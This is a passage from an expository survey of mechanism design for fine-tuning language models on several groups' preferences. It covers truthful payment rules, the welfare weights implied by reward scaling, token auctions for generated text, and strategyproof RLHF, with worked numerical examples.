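| Group 1's report | p | Group 1's valuation | Group 2's valuation minus penalty | Group 1's payment | Group 1's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (0.7, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Exaggerated (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The lie raises group 1's valuation by 0.12 but its payment by 0.21, so group 1 does better by being honest. Group 2, which is honest, pays 0.01.

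Sun and colleagues proved that the payments are never negative and that no honest group ends up below zero. A group can still end up worse off, because the starting model is already worth 0.5 to each group. Group 2 ends up with 0.47, so it would rather keep the starting model.

In this example, the provider can solve the problem by passing each group's payment to the other, which leaves both with 0.51. As long as both answers remain possible, each payment is a quarter of the squared gap between the payer's own two reported rewards, so neither group can increase the money it receives by changing its report. This is one of the quadratic exceptions to the rule that Groves payments don't balance. With other penalties, a group's report can affect what the others pay, and therefore the refund it receives.

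### When the payments are unique

Holmström's uniqueness result for Groves payments can fail when there are gaps between a party's possible types. Such gaps exist here because group sizes are whole numbers. Sun and colleagues handle them by considering a hypothetical group that likes all answers equally. Its size has no effect on the training, so a truthful rule must charge it the same amount whatever size it reports, which links the payments for different sizes.

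They conclude that if small changes in the reports cause only small changes in the model, every truthful payment rule equals theirs plus an amount that depends only on the other groups' reports. This condition holds for the penalty in the example and for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

Any truthful rule that never pays a group must charge at least as much as the paper's rule. The hypothetical indifferent group pays nothing under the paper's rule, so charging less would mean paying that group. If the truthful rule must also leave every honest group with a net benefit of at least zero, then in some cases it can charge only slightly more than the paper's rule.

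### Noise and extra training runs

In practice, the provider works from noisy estimates of the groups' rewards. If each estimate is within ε of the reported reward, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its reward model. For a group of five and an error of 0.01, the gain is at most 0.1, compared with a group valuation of up to 5.

Computing the payments is expensive, because each group's payment requires another training run without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts:

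- The provider can compare the final model with versions it saved during the main training run. This needs no extra training, but those versions depend on every group's report, so honesty is no longer guaranteed.
- It can run the extra training without each group but stop early. A group's report then can't affect its own comparison, which preserves honesty, but some payments may become negative.

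Both shortcuts assume that the main training run finds the best model, but real training only approximates it. A group could therefore gain from a false report, as with the approximate plans of Procaccia and colleagues.

### Tests with Llama 2

Sun and colleagues tested the mechanism with Llama-2 7B, a language model from Meta. In one task the model was a chat assistant, and one group cared about harmlessness and the other about humour. In the other it summarised Reddit posts, and the groups cared about quality and faithfulness respectively. The group sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. To avoid retraining for every set of reported preferences, the researchers trained one model for each reward, blended the models in different proportions and let the mechanism choose among the blends.

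One group either inflated its size or skewed its reward model against the other group's preferences. Either lie could raise its valuation, but the payments cancelled the benefit, and the group got the highest utility in every setting by reporting honestly.

In a further simulation, based on another paper's scores, a group of four wanted helpfulness, a group of five wanted harmlessness and a group of three wanted humour. The helpfulness group overstated its size.

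| Size the group reports | Its valuation | Its payment | Its utility | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (honest) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

Reporting 6 changed nothing, because the mechanism still chose the same model.

In 100,000 random simulations with five groups and ten answers, one group's valuation rose by 0.018 on average and its utility fell by 0.0056 when it moved 0.1 of reward from its least favourite answer to its favourite.

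These tests are weak evidence that the payments work, because the VCG proof already guarantees that honesty is optimal when the mechanism picks the best option from a fixed list. More informatively, the tests show that groups can gain from simple lies when there are no payments, even with scores from real reward models. The groups were hypothetical, so the tests don't show whether people would work out how to exaggerate.

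### Whether the total is a surplus in money

The objective resembles a social surplus because it adds up valuations and subtracts a penalty. It would be one if a unit of reward were worth the same amount of money to everyone and the penalty were a real cost.

Sun and colleagues rescale each reward model so that its rewards add up to 1 or its highest reward is 1. This removes any information about how much the group cares. Suppose that always getting the first answer instead of the second is worth $100,000 to group 1, and the reverse is worth $1 million to group 2. After rescaling, the rewards for the two answers could still be 0.7 and 0.3 for group 1, and 0.4 and 0.6 for group 2. Raising the probability of the first answer from 0.5 to 0.6 would then gain group 1 $10,000 and cost group 2 $100,000. The objective would still rise, because it gives a dollar of group 1's benefit 20 times as much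 weight as a dollar of group 2's.

The scale used for rewards also affects how much influence each group has. Suppose one group accepts only one answer and another is equally happy with any of a hundred. If each group's rewards must add up to 1, the first group gives its answer a reward of 1 and the second gives each of its answers 0.01, so the first group has a hundred times as much influence per member. If each group's highest reward must be 1 instead, members of both groups have equal influence.

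The scaling and the group sizes therefore act as welfare weights. Counting every member equally may be fairer than counting dollars, but the resulting total is not a monetary surplus.

The mismatch also weakens the incentive to report honestly, because the groups pay in money. Suppose a unit of reward is worth $250,000 to group 1 and $5 million to group 2, and the provider charges $250,000 per unit. If group 2 falsely reports rewards of 0 and 1, p falls to 0.2 and the group's valuation rises by 0.08, or $400,000. Its bill rises by 0.24, or $60,000, so it gains $340,000 by lying.

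One remedy is for groups to report, instead of their size, how much money a unit of reward is worth to them. The truthfulness proof also covers reports of size, so it would cover this report. The objective, except for the penalty, would then be measured in money, and richer groups would have more influence.

The penalty is not a loss to any party. Without it, the total valuation in the example is highest at a p of 1, where it is 1.10, compared with 1.02 at a p of 0.6. Moving to a p of 1 would raise group 1's valuation by 0.16 and lower group 2's by 0.08, so both would be better off if group 1 also paid group 2 0.12. The fine-tuned model is therefore not Pareto efficient unless moving away from the starting model harms someone. Moving away may cause harm if the model gets worse at things the rewards don't measure, but then the penalty should match that harm, and instead the provider chooses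 its strength. A penalty ten times as strong would give a p of 0.51.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, make the weights on each person's utility explicit. They justify adding up utilities with a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi, which shows that under certain conditions a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but doesn't determine the weights. They also show that if a designer sets a minimum welfare for each person, the best model maximises a weighted sum with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below the minimum.

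People's reports may not measure their preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up opinions on the spot when asked to rate answers. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from feedback data, the majority's view of whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also points out that if the raters are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the result doesn't reflect society's preferences.

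### Bidding for generated text

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposes an auction that does not use valuations. Several advertisers influence one piece of generated text, such as a joint advertisement for an airline and a resort. Each advertiser submits a single bid and has its own language model, which the auctioneer can query. The auction chooses the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the simplest version, the probability of each token is the average of the probabilities from the advertisers' models, weighted by their bids.

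In designing the auction, Dütting and colleagues assume very little about what advertisers want. Suppose an advertiser's own model would choose one token with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. They assume the advertiser prefers a probability of 0.7 for the first token to one of 0.8, because both are too high and 0.7 is closer to 0.6. They make no assumption about whether it prefers 0.5 or 0.8, because one is too low and the other too high.

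The payments extend Vickrey's second-price rule. If, for a given random draw, an advertiser's bid switches the token to one it wants to appear more often, it pays the lowest bid that would have caused the switch. It pays nothing if a bid of zero would have produced the same token. Suppose one advertiser's model would choose "beach" 80% of the time, its rival's model would choose it 20% of the time, and both bid 1. "Beach" then appears half the time, and the first advertiser pays about 0.12 per token on average.

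Without valuations, there is no total surplus to maximise. The weighted average minimises a bid-weighted measure of how far the output is from each advertiser's model, but that doesn't show that the output has the highest total value to the advertisers. Dütting and colleagues considered it unrealistic to ask for a value for every possible output. They also assumed that the auctioneer knows each advertiser's true model, whereas Sun and colleagues address the problem of lying about preferences.

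### Separate models

The provider could also fine-tune several models instead of one. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes learning a separate reward model for each person or for each cluster of similar people. In the two-group example, fine-tuning separately with the same penalty would give group 1 a p of 0.7 and group 2 a p of 0.4. The total valuation would be 1.10 instead of 1.02, so a second model is worth having if it costs less than 0.08. Models for smaller clusters fit their members better but have less training data.

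Park and colleagues describe a family of rules for combining rewards when one model has to serve everyone. The rules range from giving each answer the lowest reward anyone assigns it to giving it the highest, with the ordinary average in between. The choice of rule therefore also determines whose preferences count for more.

The paper also considers raters who exaggerate their preferences. Each rater reports a set of probabilities showing how strongly they favour each answer, and the mechanism imposes costs that make honest reporting their best strategy. The combined probabilities maximise welfare, but a rater's welfare depends on how far their own probabilities are from the group's, not on how much money they would give up to bring the two closer.

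### Honest feedback without payments

Charging the people who rate answers is often impractical. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what a provider can achieve without payments. It proves that one dishonest rater can make an existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly by exaggerating a preference about something that matters to no one.

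They also proved that with k raters, no truthful method can guarantee more than 1/k of the maximum total welfare. The proof turns the feedback problem into an election. By a classic theorem on voting, a truthful rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one voter does badly when everyone else disagrees with that voter, and choosing between two options does badly when nobody likes either.

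Their own method only approximately removes the incentive to rate dishonestly. It estimates how much each rater cares about each feature of an answer, then takes the median estimate for each feature. Suppose a third group joins the two in the example and values the answers at 0.45 and 0.55. The total still favours the first answer, by 0.1, but the median group prefers the second. Group 1 can't change this by exaggerating, but the strength of its preference no longer counts. Under extra assumptions, including that the model can adjust each feature independently, the welfare loss shrinks to zero as the number of raters grows, provided the number of ratings from each grows much faster.

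Wojtowicz and colleagues study truthful rules that settle each question by a vote. In one of them, random dictatorship, the model answers each question as a randomly chosen person would want. In the two-group example, equal chances give a p of 0.5, so the groups do no better than with the starting model.

The rule can do much worse when a few people care strongly. Suppose nine people would each gain 1 from the first answer and the tenth person would lose 100. The model would give the first answer 90% of the time, though a coin toss would be better for the group. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the loss has no limit in the worst case. But on real data about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the rule lost only a limited share of the maximum welfare. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences and differed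 in how strong those preferences were.

They also found that pooling everyone's ratings, the usual practice, has the same effect on welfare as answering each question the way a random rater would. Pooling is truthful if the raters are perfectly consistent. This is compatible with the findings of Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose examples of manipulable methods estimate each rater's preferences separately, including their strength. The result assumes that training and real use involve the same mix of questions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that raters can have a reason to misreport when their preferences depend on context that the model can't see.

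A provider can discourage lies more directly when it can later check the answers. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider a navigation app that asks its users which of two traffic reports is correct. Road sensors later show which report was correct, and the app gives more weight to users who were right. Hao and Duan proved that honesty is then optimal and that the total shortfall in accuracy grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Under the median rule, it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Their method aims for accuracy rather than total value to users, and it needs a correct answer to check against, which a hospital would not have when deciding whether its patients should get cautious or friendly answers.
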